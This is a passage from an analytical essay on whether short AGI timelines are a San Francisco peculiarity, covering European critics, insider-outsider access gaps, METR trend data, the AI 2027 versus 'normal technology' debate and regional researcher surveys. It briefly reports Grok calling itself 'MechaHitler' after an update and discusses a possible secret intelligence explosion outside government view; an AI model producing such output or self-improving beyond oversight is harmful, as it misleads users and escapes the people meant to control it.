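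A belief in near AGI doesn't have to make Europeans dependent, because it also gives them a strong reason to want a European laboratory that can build it. Some Europeans draw that conclusion. In 2025, the year of her disputed forecast, von der Leyen described European AI as essential to the continent's independence. By September 2026 she was saying that Europe didn't need to develop the frontier technology to get the most value from it. Narayanan, Kapoor and Ding would probably approve, since they all think that using a technology well matters more than inventing it. For critics of American power, the approach is sensible but awkward, because Europe would be using other people's models. Nicole Lemke of the think tank interface told Soares and Jahangir that even this strategy needs technical depth in models and hardware, or the advantage won't last.

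### What the critics stand to gain

European critics ask who profits from AGI talk, and their own commercial interests deserve the same scrutiny. Mensch has the clearest interest. His company, Mistral, competes with American model developers, and customers who expect a San Francisco company to build AGI have less reason to sign a long contract with Mistral. LeCun, now also in Paris, is in a similar position.

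Mistral's record also shows that people who don't believe in AGI can oppose regulation as strongly as those who do. In 2023 the company lobbied against strict rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act, with help from Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become its adviser. In July 2025 Mensch joined other European executives in asking for a two-year pause in applying the Act.

The scholars and campaigners gain readers, grants and invitations to testify by criticizing Silicon Valley, but nothing comparable to a share in an $81 billion offering. Their interest comes more from their expertise, since people who have spent their careers on surveillance or working conditions tend to think those problems deserve the attention now going to superintelligence. They may be right, but an AI forecast's effect on funding for other subjects doesn't show whether the forecast is accurate.

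Europe also has many people who gain from the AI boom. The Commission's special envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, had to suspend his work on the boards of C3.ai and Google Cloud while he holds the post, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place* (2026). The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced AI chips, so it earns more as long as the labs keep buying them. In September 2025 it became the largest shareholder in Mistral by investing €1.3 billion, so Mensch, who doesn't believe in AGI, now gets part of his funding from a company that profits from the labs' pursuit of it.

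## The insiders' reply that critics lack contact with frontier systems

Insiders reply that their critics are parochial too. They think a critic in Paris or Washington who has never worked with a frontier system judges AI by what is nearby, often an old chatbot. At the end of 2025, Fortune's AI reporter Sharon Goldman wrote that people in Silicon Valley often complain that outsiders think AI has stalled or produces only slop.

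Some insiders reply that critics use worse systems, and others say critics haven't spent enough time with the good ones. Still others say critics look at what AI can do today and ignore how fast it is changing.

### Free chatbots and paid agents

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later ran AI at Tesla, made the argument about access in a post on X in April 2026. He thought many people had settled their opinion of AI after trying the free version of ChatGPT the year before, and had also watched videos of its voice mode failing to work out whether to walk or drive to the car wash. He accepted that these failures were real but said such models gave little idea of what paid agents such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code could do.

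Few people have seen those agents at work. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* reported in July 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million paying subscribers, roughly one for every eighteen users. Nearly half of American adults used chatbots, mostly to look things up. Price is one barrier to using agents. Another, according to The Atlantic's *The Post-Chatbot Era Has Begun*, is that they can be intimidating to set up. Its author runs Claude Code from a terminal, the text-only window that programmers use.

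Axios compares this divide with the gap in access to electricity in 1930, when nearly 90% of American urban homes had it but only about 10% of farms did. A farmer who correctly saw no benefit from electric light on their own farm would have been wrong to conclude much from that about electricity in general.

Matt Shumer, an AI entrepreneur, put the argument more bluntly in an essay published in February. Losey's *Something Big Is Happening — But Not What You Think* reports that the essay drew more than 80 million views within days. In the version that Fortune (2026) ran, Shumer says the free tools are "over a year behind" the paid ones. He says anyone who still thinks progress is hitting a wall either hasn't used current models, has an incentive to play AI down, or is judging from memories of 2024.

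Shumer may be right about people who deny the progress, but many of his critics don't deny it. Losey agreed that something big was happening and argued about how people should control it. Fortune's *Something big is happening in AI* (2026), a reply to Shumer, accepts that AI completes long, complex tasks at record speed but calls most of his other conclusions irresponsible. It notes that Shumer laments how few people are shaping the future, yet describes building whole apps from a few sentences that anyone could type.

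Karpathy's second point makes his post better than Shumer's essay. He wrote that even people who pay $200 a month may miss the progress, because it is steepest in programming, mathematics and research. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the result, which is easier for a program with tests than for an essay. Companies also concentrate on the skills that business customers pay most for. People who use the best agents professionally for technical work therefore see "staggering" improvements, while someone who asks the same company's best model for advice or help with a letter may see much less improvement.

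This concession also helps the critics. A personnel manager who finds the latest model only slightly better than the last may be right about her own work. A programmer who assumes her job will soon change as much as his did is generalising from the field where AI improves fastest. Karpathy gives good reason to believe insiders' reports about code, but he also explains how they could overestimate progress elsewhere.

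### Sixteen hours a day with agents

In January 2026, Kevin Roose, then a technology columnist at The New York Times, wrote in a post that he had never seen "such a yawning inside/outside gap." People in San Francisco, he said, were putting "multi-agent claudeswarms" (teams of AI agents) in charge of their lives and consulting chatbots before every decision. In a second post, he wrote that he wanted to believe everyone could learn to do this, but feared that restrictive IT policies had produced a generation of office workers who would never fully catch up.

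Gizmodo answered with *Thanks But No Thanks on the Claudeswarms, Kevin Roose*. Its writer found Roose condescending and his examples small. Roose had spent about two hours making an app that saves articles to read later, and listeners to his podcast had made a wallpaper calculator and a game to get children to do housework. The writer called this busywork for fun and said that Claude Code couldn't keep a Halloween werewolf upright on the lawn. He suggested that AI looks like a god in San Francisco because it is close to being a software engineer, and many people there already regard software engineers as gods.

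The joke makes much the same point as Karpathy's post. But the hobby projects are better evidence than Gizmodo allowed, because people who had never programmed were now making working software. Roose's claim also implies that other people will react as people in San Francisco did once they have the same experience. There are small signs of this. Someone suggested to Karpathy that OpenClaw, an AI agent, drew so much attention because it gave many non-technical people their first contact with the latest agents. *Bimodal AI Beliefs*, a forum post, describes a similar moment in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its free r1 model and many people first saw a model reason at length.

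*Bimodal AI Beliefs* also explains how two intelligent people can use similar tools, come to opposite conclusions, and each find more reason over time to think the other foolish. A newcomer who has heard great claims for a chatbot asks it harder and harder questions on a subject she knows until it gets one wrong, then decides it is a toy. A regular user learns which tasks suit the model and how to word a request, gets better at noticing mistakes, and forgives them because the rest is so useful.

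This account fits a March 2026 Anthropic report, cited in Axios' *The three realities of AI*, in which experienced users attempted harder tasks and succeeded more often. But people who got poor results may have stopped using the product, so practice may explain only part of the difference.

Long hours with agents can also give a misleading picture. In *AI enthusiasts are in a race against time*, Charity Majors (2026) describes a conference talk by a man who said AI had let him finish rewrites in weeks that would once have taken a year or more. Majors knew many of his colleagues, who agreed that he had made some progress but called the projects a horror show. Months later, some teams were still cleaning up. His colleagues knew the agents less well than he did but knew more about the problems his work had caused the company. In one well-known study, programmers misjudged whether AI was making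 them faster.

Karpathy said on a podcast that he spends 16 hours a day giving commands to swarms of agents and hurries to use up his monthly allowance. He must know far more than most critics about what agents can do in an afternoon, but those hours leave him little time to learn what happens in other workplaces, such as a planning office.

### Separate camps

By spring 2026, journalists were writing about the gap itself. After Nvidia's developer conference in San Jose, Abram Brown of The Information wrote in *AI's Enthusiasm Chasm* that the difference between Silicon Valley and other parts of the world was "chasmic". In April, Axios divided people into power users, doubters who still think of AI as a glitchy chatbot, and resisters who understand AI, think they know where it is heading and want no part of it.

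Contact with better AI won't necessarily persuade people who resist it. Goldman uses AI every day and calls it incredible, but she argues that public scepticism is a rational response to worries about jobs, bills and who will benefit. Better access wouldn't resolve those worries, and a more impressive model might make them worse.

*We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, September 2026) contrasts a mid-career manager with an Anthropic data scientist. The manager uses AI for searches and emails and doesn't understand the hype. The data scientist watches rapidly improving models all day, then spends nights and weekends discussing them with similar people. VandeHei and Allen use this contrast to explain why insiders are so alarmed, but a critic could use the same portrait to illustrate the charge of parochialism.

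They also point out that the labs use new models weeks before the public does and have early training data on future models months in advance. Even the most expensive subscription doesn't provide this access. The July Axios article describes a hierarchy that rises from free users to paying users, power users, people with access to previews and finally company insiders. OpenAI first gave its Sol model only to selected partners, and Anthropic was still restricting its more powerful Mythos to a small number of trusted organisations.

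Insiders therefore know some things first. But their lead is only weeks or months, while the disputed forecasts cover the next several years, and it is uncertain whether private knowledge improves those forecasts at all. Outsiders also can't check claims about models they aren't allowed to use. If insiders can answer every objection by citing a newer and more secret system, outsiders have no evidence to assess and can only take the claim on trust.

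### Snapshots and slopes

The argument from trends doesn't require trust because anyone can check the published data. Julian Schrittwieser, an Anthropic researcher who had worked on the game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero at DeepMind, made this argument in an essay on 27 September 2025. As PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data* recounts, he compared talk of an AI bubble to the first weeks of COVID-19, when politicians and journalists treated a global pandemic as remote long after the exponential trend had made it obvious. A person who tries a model and finds mistakes learns only about its abilities at that time. Schrittwieser wanted people to look at the rate of improvement, and he forecast that by mid-2026 models would be able to work on their own for a full eight-hour day.

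Models reached that level on METR's measurements months early. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that in August 2025 GPT-5 could do tasks that take people three hours, and that by February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks that take them 12 hours. Both figures are for METR's usual software tasks at its usual 50% success rate, so they don't mean that anyone could leave a model alone with an arbitrary day's work. Still, Schrittwieser used public data to make a forecast with a specific date when many people thought progress had stalled, and he was right on the measure he chose.

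Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls this kind of reasoning the "trillion pound baby fallacy". A baby may double its weight in its first four months, but nobody expects it to keep doubling at that rate. A baby of seven and a half pounds that did would weigh more than a trillion pounds at the age of twelve. Marcus expects limits on energy and chips to slow AI progress, and he suspects that companies build their tools to do well on the software tasks that the curve measures.

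*Position*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, makes a related argument with METR's own data. An S-shaped curve looks exponential at first, then passes a midpoint and flattens. The paper fits such a curve and puts the midpoint in June 2025, already in the past. The later results don't look like a flattening curve. The longest tasks went from three hours in August to six in December and twelve in February, so both the hours added per month and the rate of doubling increased.

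The same paper makes a better point about where the growth comes from. It suggests that the underlying language models had levelled off and that training models to reason added a second S-curve on top of the first. If so, the trend will continue only as long as researchers keep finding new sources of improvement. They have so far, but the trend doesn't show whether they will again.

COVID-19 is a useful comparison. Infections can't double forever, any more than a baby's weight can, but they doubled for long enough to change the world. The important question is how many times a quantity doubles before its growth slows. A system that can do 12-hour software tasks needs just under four more doublings to do tasks that take a working month, which is much more plausible than the 37 doublings needed to produce a trillion-pound baby. It is harder to predict what such a system would change outside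 software.

### "Profoundly abnormal" technology

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by Scott Alexander and the *AI 2027* team, combines several of these arguments in a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. It disputes six of their claims, beginning with their view that advanced AI will spread slowly.

Alexander and his co-authors think Narayanan and Kapoor studied the wrong adopters. A hospital that wanted a sepsis tool had to hold meetings, pay millions, connect the tool to its records and train its doctors. A doctor who wants a second opinion from ChatGPT types a question, often without asking permission. They conclude that the most aggressive users will set the speed of adoption. One of their examples is Grok, the chatbot built into X, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an update in July 2025. X took it down briefly, then restored it, and millions of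 people went on asking it factual questions.

Their figures are less persuasive. They cite a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor's figure from the American Medical Association, that only 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for help with a diagnosis, suggests the result depends heavily on the question. Alexander, a doctor in the San Francisco Bay Area, vouches for the 76% because it "feels like the right number" among his colleagues, but this is judging a profession by the people nearby, which is what critics accuse San Francisco of doing.

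The argument is stronger for the adopters who matter most in *AI 2027*: the labs, the government and the military. The Pentagon signed $800 million of contracts with four AI companies in 2025, over a year earlier than in the scenario. A contract doesn't prove effective use, but Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly left military AI out of their analysis, so there is a real gap in it.

Alexander and his co-authors also reject the idea that the world limits how fast learning can happen. Self-driving cars took two decades to develop, but some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice. They infer that development was slow because AI learns little from each example, a weakness that researchers could fix. One reader, who has taught adults to ride motorcycles, replied that pupils steer correctly without being told how, as if evolution had supplied much of the skill. Even a car that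 learned to drive in an afternoon would have to cover many miles before anyone could measure how often it kills people.

Narayanan and Kapoor think people are already near the limit in persuasion and forecasting. The rebuttal is that this depends on which people they mean. An observer in 1980 would have taken professional pundits for the best possible forecasters. An observer in 2010 would have chosen individual superforecasters, and a later one would have chosen teams of them. This is a good reason not to assume that today's best is the limit, though it doesn't show how much higher the limit is. Alexander and his co-authors concede that forecasting may be close to it.

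Alexander and his co-authors say their deepest disagreement with Narayanan is about self-improvement. They expect AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years and to produce systems so capable that present estimates of what AI can't do will be irrelevant. If that is the deepest disagreement, contact with today's models can't settle it, because neither Alexander nor Narayanan has used the systems in dispute.

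*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a later critique written in 2026, concedes much of the argument about diffusion. It accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. It argues that slow adoption tells us about institutions rather than about AI itself, which may still change what it means to be human. This position is coherent, but it leaves the economists' forecasts for the next decade largely intact.

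### What both sides signed

In July 2025, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a two-day workshop at which people from both camps looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Anthropic, then drafted a joint statement, which Asterisk published that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor signed it, as did Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*.

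The eleven-point statement depends on a demanding definition of "strong AGI": systems that learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything people do, faster and cheaper.

| What both sides agreed | What they still disputed |
|---|---|
| Before strong AGI, AI will be a normal technology | Whether it might stop being normal somewhat earlier |
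| Strong AGI in the near future would not be normal | Whether a lab could build it without long experience in the real world |
| AI will probably saturate most existing benchmarks soon | How much benchmark scores reveal about real work |
| AI may still fail at everyday tasks in 2029, and strong AGI may not arrive this decade | Whether such failures will last five to ten years or much longer |
| AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet | How much bigger it could become |
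| Nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making AI behave as people intend | Whether other controls would be enough for strong AGI |
| AI must not make important decisions or control critical systems | Whether people could hand over more once they had strong assurances |
| Transparency, auditing and reporting are beneficial | |
| Governments must be able to track the AI industry | |
| The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | |
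| A secret intelligence explosion would be bad, and governments should watch for one | Whether self-improvement would cause an explosion at all |

The third point shows that little of this dispute comes from ignorance of the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that by 2027 or 2028 a single system might outscore the best human experts on every benchmark the leading labs were then reporting. They still expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Someone who already expects AI to improve that much wouldn't change their forecast about jobs after using Claude Code for an hour.

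The second point commits them to more than their original essay did. They agreed that if strong AGI is developed and deployed within a decade, the normal-technology view has failed or is no longer useful. This makes their thesis falsifiable, though only under a strict definition of strong AGI.

The *AI 2027* team conceded, "though only barely", that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. Their median dates were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland, and all three medians had moved later since April. Lifland and Kokotajlo have more recently forecast that AI could replace a lab's whole research staff in 2027, so it is doubtful that they would agree to the same statement today.

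Both sides also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. If mathematics counts as science, the proofs of 2026 have already made that forecast look much too cautious. *AI 2027* made this mistake even though it was written by people in closer contact with the industry.

### Which critics the reply reaches

The reply is effective against doubts that rest on weak or old systems. Examples include Horowitz and Kahn's remark that the best models still reasoned as shallowly as those of 2022, Luc Julia's toolbox comparison, and Watters's claim that AI doesn't work as advertised. More time with current agents might well have changed what these critics wrote.

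The reply doesn't apply to LeCun, a former chief AI scientist at Meta. He may be wrong about language models, but lack of contact with them wouldn't be the reason. More contact also wouldn't settle Brooks's doubts about whether robots can feel what they are holding, because he could use the best coding agent every day without learning anything about that.

This reply is weakest against the economists. Moll and Imas already believe in an explosion of capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey asked economists to assume very rapid progress, which in effect made up for any lack of access to frontier systems, yet the respondents' growth forecasts were still far lower than those common in San Francisco. Insiders can argue that these forecasts are too low, but they would need to make the case on spending, regulation and weak links rather than with a better demonstration of what the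 systems can do.

Tyler Cowen's views are hard to reconcile with the claim that critics simply don't understand exponentials. Alexander and his co-authors quote his column of 3 March 2020, which contrasted "growthers", who extrapolated the spread of COVID-19, with "base-raters", who expected the world to change slowly, as it usually does. Cowen wasn't sure who was right, but his study of exponential growth in economies made him more worried. Yet he expects AI to raise economic growth only slightly.

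The gap that insiders complain about is also evidence for the critics. If most people still use a free chatbot as a search engine years after ChatGPT appeared, and managers with access to better tools use them to write emails, then AI is spreading more slowly than it is improving. Roose blamed restrictive IT policies for keeping office workers away from agents, and Narayanan and Kapoor would call those policies a bottleneck.

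## Is belief in near AGI peculiar to San Francisco, and would it matter if it were?

Critics who call short timelines parochial and insiders who say outsiders don't understand AI both assume that belief in near AGI is found mainly in San Francisco. Surveys of AI researchers only partly support this, and they show a regional difference that neither side discusses much.

### What researchers in different regions expect

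*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey that asked researchers when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". As a group, they gave even odds of this within 45 years. Those with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected it in 30 years, and those with undergraduate degrees from North America expected it in 74. For the two countries with the most respondents, the figures were 28 years for China and 76 for the United States.

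A decade ago, researchers educated in North America were the most sceptical of the three groups. After allowing for seniority, question wording and similar factors, their typical wait was about 2.9 times as long as the Asian one, and the European wait was about 1.7 times as long. The step that matters most to San Francisco's argument is automating AI research. Europeans expected machines to be able to replace AI researchers in 80 years, Asians in 109 and North Americans in 124.

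*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar survey conducted in 2019. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest one, conducted in October 2023.

| Survey | Who received it | Replies | Even odds of human-level AI | Researchers educated in Asia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at two machine-learning conferences | 352 of 1,634 (21%) | 2061 | 44 years sooner than North America |
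| 2019 | Authors at the same two conferences | 524 of 2,652 (20%), of whom 296 gave usable forecasts | 2060 | Wait 49% shorter than North America's |
| 2023 | Authors at six leading conferences and journals | 2,778 of 18,459 (15%) | 2047 | 11 years sooner than everyone else |

The 2019 survey used an easier definition, under which machines had to beat the typical paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. Its regional gap is also less secure, because it was statistically significant when Zhang and colleagues considered only people's backgrounds, but not when they added work experience, attitudes and question wording. They found no clear difference between academics and people in industry, which counts against the view that a job at a technology company shortens timelines. But the survey was three years before ChatGPT, and few of those industry researchers can have worked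 at what we would now call a frontier lab.

All three surveys define region by where people studied as undergraduates, so a researcher who studied in Beijing and now works at Google in California counts as Asian. The results therefore show how forecasts vary with people's backgrounds, but the charge of parochialism is about their present surroundings.

The wording of the questions also matters more than geography. In 2023, half the respondents estimated the probability of human-level AI by given years, and the other half estimated the years by which it would reach given probabilities. The first group put a 50% chance 34 years away, and the second put it 17 years away. When Grace and colleagues asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date moved from 2047 to 2116, though the two ought to mean nearly the same thing. The 11-year gap between regions is small by comparison.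 The respondents also expected AI to take 27 years to solve a problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem, but it took about three.

Newer regional figures are hard to find. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (April 2026) still relies on the 2023 survey and warns that such samples may contain too many optimists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is more recent but doesn't break its results down by region. In April and May, the institute asked a panel when most of the panel's members would agree that AGI exists. The definition covers only non-physical work, so doubts about robotics can't explain a late forecast. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it does, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters said 2047.

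One older survey included a group of European researchers. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran it in 2012 and 2013 for *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (posted online in 2025). Members of the Greek AI association gave 2050 as their median date for even odds of human-level AI, the same as the world's most-cited AI researchers. People who had attended conferences on AGI said 2040. Only 26 Greeks replied, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that an interest in AGI affected the answers more than being in Greece did.

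### The Bay Area itself

No survey of AI researchers appears to separate the Bay Area from everywhere else, so nobody has properly tested whether belief in near AGI is peculiar to the region.

A poll at an AI conference in San Francisco comes closest to testing this. *Cerebral valley conference ai anonymous survey* reports more than 300 participants, of whom company founders were the largest group, followed by investors. They guessed when an independent committee would declare that AGI had arrived, as OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft requires, and the most common answer was 2030. That is twenty years before the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect their own panel to agree that it has arrived. The questions differ, and the most common answer isn't a median, but a gap this large probably reflects a real difference of opinion. However, the difference is between people who start and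 fund AI companies and a broader group of experts, and a founders' conference in London could show the same gap.

Simply living near the AI labs doesn't seem to give people the outlook of those who work there. *The Bay Area Stands Alone on AI* (Klaus and Baldassare, 2025) describes a survey of Californians in which employed people around San Francisco were more likely than others to use AI daily at work and less likely to think that AI would mean fewer jobs. Jasmine Sun found nearly the opposite view of jobs among the city's AI researchers, who quietly expect mass displacement.

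A Bay Area writer told friends that half the people at NeurIPS, the field's largest conference, wouldn't know what AGI was. *My hobby* recounts how the writer then asked 38 people at the 2024 conference what the letters stood for. 63% knew, and one person guessed "Amazon general intelligence". Knowing the abbreviation is different from having a view on human-level AI, but the result suggests that many AI researchers spent little time on a subject that dominates conversation in San Francisco.

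Members of the public are even less likely to believe in near AGI. In *My hobby*'s polls, the share of Americans who thought superhuman AI would ever be possible rose from 25% in mid-2025 to 35% some months later. In Sweden, many respondents to *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) thought human-level AI was more than 20 years away.

All this suggests that expecting human-level AI within a few decades is common among AI researchers almost everywhere. Expecting it by about 2030 is much less common and may be peculiar to San Francisco.

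### Believers elsewhere and doubters nearby

Even so, some of the best-known believers in short timelines have never been part of the San Francisco scene. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote in 2009 that he expected human-level AI around 2028, and he still gave that date even odds in 2023. He formed this view years before DeepMind existed, while living in New Zealand, New York, Switzerland and London. Hardly anyone was funding AGI research then, so neither San Francisco nor its money can explain his view.

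Geoffrey Hinton, in Toronto, used to think that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away. In 2023, after seeing what the new language models could do, he shortened his estimate to 5 to 20 years and left Google to speak freely about the danger. In Hangzhou, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that AGI might be two, five or ten years away. A Chinese hedge fund financed DeepSeek, and Liang hired mostly from Chinese universities.

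Some European policy researchers also take early dates seriously. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, a report for RAND Europe (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), calls it plausible that AGI will emerge between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier. CFG, a Brussels think tank that helped write the report, wants the President of the European Commission to order a study of how Europe should prepare for AGI, with the same political weight as Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness.

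Doubters also live close to the labs. Alison Gopnik, who thinks of large models as a cultural technology like print, works at Berkeley, across the bay from San Francisco. Michael Jordan worked there too when he argued in 2018 that the fixation on imitating human intelligence was distracting engineers from building reliable systems that serve large numbers of people. In 2025, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu said on a podcast that AGI was probably decades away, although they had just founded a San Francisco company that aims to automate all work. Later that year, Andrej Karpathy wrote that his timelines were five to ten times as pessimistic as those at a typical San Francisco AI house party.

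These cases rule out the crude version of the charge, that the city produces the belief, but they are weaker evidence that people in different places reached it independently. Legg has said that he got much of his view from a book by the American futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose exponential curves also influenced many people in California. He and Demis Hassabis met Peter Thiel, an early investor in DeepMind, through a San Francisco conference on superintelligence. Google has owned DeepMind since 2014, and Hinton worked for Google for ten years. The believers are in several countries, but many have read the same books and papers and taken money from the same companies.

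### Why a belief's origin doesn't refute it

Even if the critics are right that most people with short timelines would give them up if they moved away and worked in another industry, that wouldn't show that the timelines are wrong. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. For example, the chemist August Kekulé said that he discovered benzene's ring structure after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail, and he was right about the structure even though dreams are an unreliable guide to chemistry.

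C. S. Lewis called a version of this mistake "Bulverism", which means assuming that someone is wrong and then explaining how they came to hold their mistaken view. He named it after an imaginary boy, Ezekiel Bulver, who hears his mother tell his father, "You say that because you are a man", and concludes that he never needs to refute anyone again. Much of the writing about AGI as a religion comes close to Bulverism, and so do insiders when they attribute every doubt to the use of outdated AI models.

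But the origin of a belief matters a great deal when people treat the belief as evidence. Very few people can judge for themselves whether AI will soon automate research, so the rest ask what the experts think. They can then reasonably ask whether those experts would say the same thing if it weren't true.

In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot, working in Nancy, announced a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays. Dozens of other scientists, most of them French, soon reported seeing its effects, while scientists abroad mostly saw nothing. The American physicist Robert Wood visited Nancy the next year and, in the darkened room, secretly removed the prism that was supposed to spread the rays into a spectrum. Blondlot's readings didn't change. Many honest colleagues had agreed with him, but their agreement was no evidence for N-rays, because they would have reported seeing them whether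 or not the rays existed.

Probability theory makes this precise. Someone who learns that insiders agree should update like this:

new odds = old odds × P(they agree, if AGI is near) / P(they agree, if it isn't)

Suppose a person thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI is near, or odds of one to four. Insiders would be 90% likely to agree if it were near and 30% likely if it weren't. Their agreement then triples the odds and raises the chance to 43%. If selection and money would make them 80% likely to agree even if AGI were far off, their agreement raises the chance only to 22%.

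In that case the person's estimate stays at about the 20% they started with. Going lower would be a mistake, because worthless testimony isn't evidence for the opposite. Exposing the insiders' motives only means that people have to look at the other evidence, though critics sometimes write as if it makes AGI less likely.

The number of believers adds less than it seems to, for a similar reason. If one person's belief raises the chance from 20% to 22%, ten people who reached that belief independently would together raise it to about 45%. If nine of them copied the tenth, it would stay at 22%. A statement with 1,386 signatures is therefore much weaker evidence than 1,386 independent observations would be.

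### Whether the belief responds to evidence

San Francisco can't be as badly off as Nancy, because its forecasts change. The *AI 2027* team lengthened its timelines in 2025 and shortened them again in 2026 as new measurements came in. Forecasts in the worldwide surveys also changed when the technology did. Between 2016 and 2022, the researchers' even-odds date moved only one year, from 2061 to 2060. It then moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, as ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released.

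Some of that jump looks more like a change of mood than a careful reassessment of what AI could do. The 2022 and 2023 surveys both asked about 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, and the predicted dates for these moved earlier by only one year on average. For 11 of the tasks, the dates moved later. A careful reassessment would probably have changed the dates for specific tasks more and the general date less.

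Selection can also hide changes of mind. A researcher who decides that AGI is forty years away has less reason to stay at a company that exists to build it. If that researcher leaves, those who remain will still agree, and it will seem to a visitor that no one has abandoned the consensus.

Evidence about what AI can already do is much less vulnerable to shared local bias, because outsiders can check it themselves. A mathematician in Warsaw who distrusts Californian views on AI can still run this year's computer-checked proofs through the checker. Nobody can check a claim about what AI will do in 2030 this way, so it still matters whether the people making such forecasts think independently.

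### The same test in universities, Washington and Brussels

The philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that students of his generation who went to Oxford generally accepted a technical distinction about truth and meaning, while those who went to Harvard generally rejected it. Both groups had arguments, but it bothered Cohen that he would probably have found the other side's arguments convincing if he had studied at Harvard.

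Academic doubts about AGI deserve the same scrutiny. Many respondents to the AAAI survey worked at universities that can't afford to train the largest models. In the 2023 survey, 44% of those asked thought they didn't disagree much with the typical AI researcher about timing. The forecasts were spread over many decades, so researchers can evidently believe they share a consensus when there isn't one.

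People in Washington who have spent years trying to reform Pentagon procurement recommend that reform as the answer to AI. They may well be right, but they would probably recommend it whether AGI was three years away or thirty, so their recommendation is little evidence of how soon AGI will arrive. The same goes for officials who want to race China, since they wanted to compete with it before they had heard of AGI.

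The signatories of the letter to von der Leyen in Brussels, like the lab employees, put their names to a text that someone else had written. In both cases, people who already agreed were the most likely to sign, so anyone who discounts one list for this reason has to discount the other as well.

A cluster of believers can still be right, since people may also gather where the evidence is. In early 1940 most physicists thought an atomic bomb would need an impractical amount of uranium. Two refugees in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that about a pound of uranium-235 might be enough. Their figure was too low, but they were right that a bomb was practical, and for a while only a small circle of physicists knew it. They persuaded the British government by writing down the calculation, which a committee of other scientists then checked, rather than by pointing out how many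 of their friends agreed.

San Francisco could be like Birmingham in this respect, because AI companies see their own systems first. That would explain why insiders' views differ from other people's, even without hype. But outsiders can't tell whether insiders have private evidence or share an illusion until somebody publishes the evidence. METR's access to Anthropic's data is therefore more useful than confident posts, and Anthropic's redactions are frustrating for the same reason.

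### Direction, speed and scale

Each main claim of the San Francisco view combines a direction of change with a speed and a scale, so Williams doesn't accept or reject the view as a whole. For example, AI may increasingly do the work of improving AI without causing an intelligence explosion within a few years. Williams thinks the best sceptical arguments count only against the speed and scale.

Williams is generally suspicious of extraordinary claims. Insiders are predicting the largest and fastest change in human history, and most predictions of that kind fail. But he doesn't dismiss these insiders as frauds like Elizabeth Holmes, whose blood-testing company sold a machine that didn't work. AI plainly does work, and those who take the prediction seriously include pioneers of the field and people with strong forecasting records. He also rejects the idea that human abilities depend on something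 mysterious that no machine could reproduce.

His responsible sceptics come from different places and professions. They include the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, Arvind Narayanan at Princeton, and Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind. Krier's inclusion shows that a person can work at a frontier lab and still doubt the most dramatic forecasts.

Calling short timelines "directionally correct" can be too generous, though. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to keep improving and eventually to transform the economy, and hardly anyone serious disputes that direction. A short timeline is a claim about speed, so a transformation that took decades wouldn't prove it right.

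Critics who treated AGI as pure fantasy were wrong about where the technology was going, and the surveys show that expecting AGI eventually was never peculiar to San Francisco. Insiders who expect it by 2030 are making a much more unusual claim, and their agreement with one another is weak evidence for it.

Williams also insists that none of the sceptical arguments he knows is decisive, so sceptics have to accept that the "crazy AI people" might be right. He thinks this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, assuming it arrives this century, which implies a chance of roughly 20% overall. A government that ignored San Francisco and listened only to that panel would still have good reason to prepare.

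## Do insiders know more or forecast better?

Insiders' agreement would deserve more weight if they had information that others lack or a better forecasting record. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor argued in *Is AI progress slowing down?* (December 2024) that insiders have no great advantage in either respect. They advised everyone, especially journalists and policymakers, to stop deferring to insiders about the future of technology.

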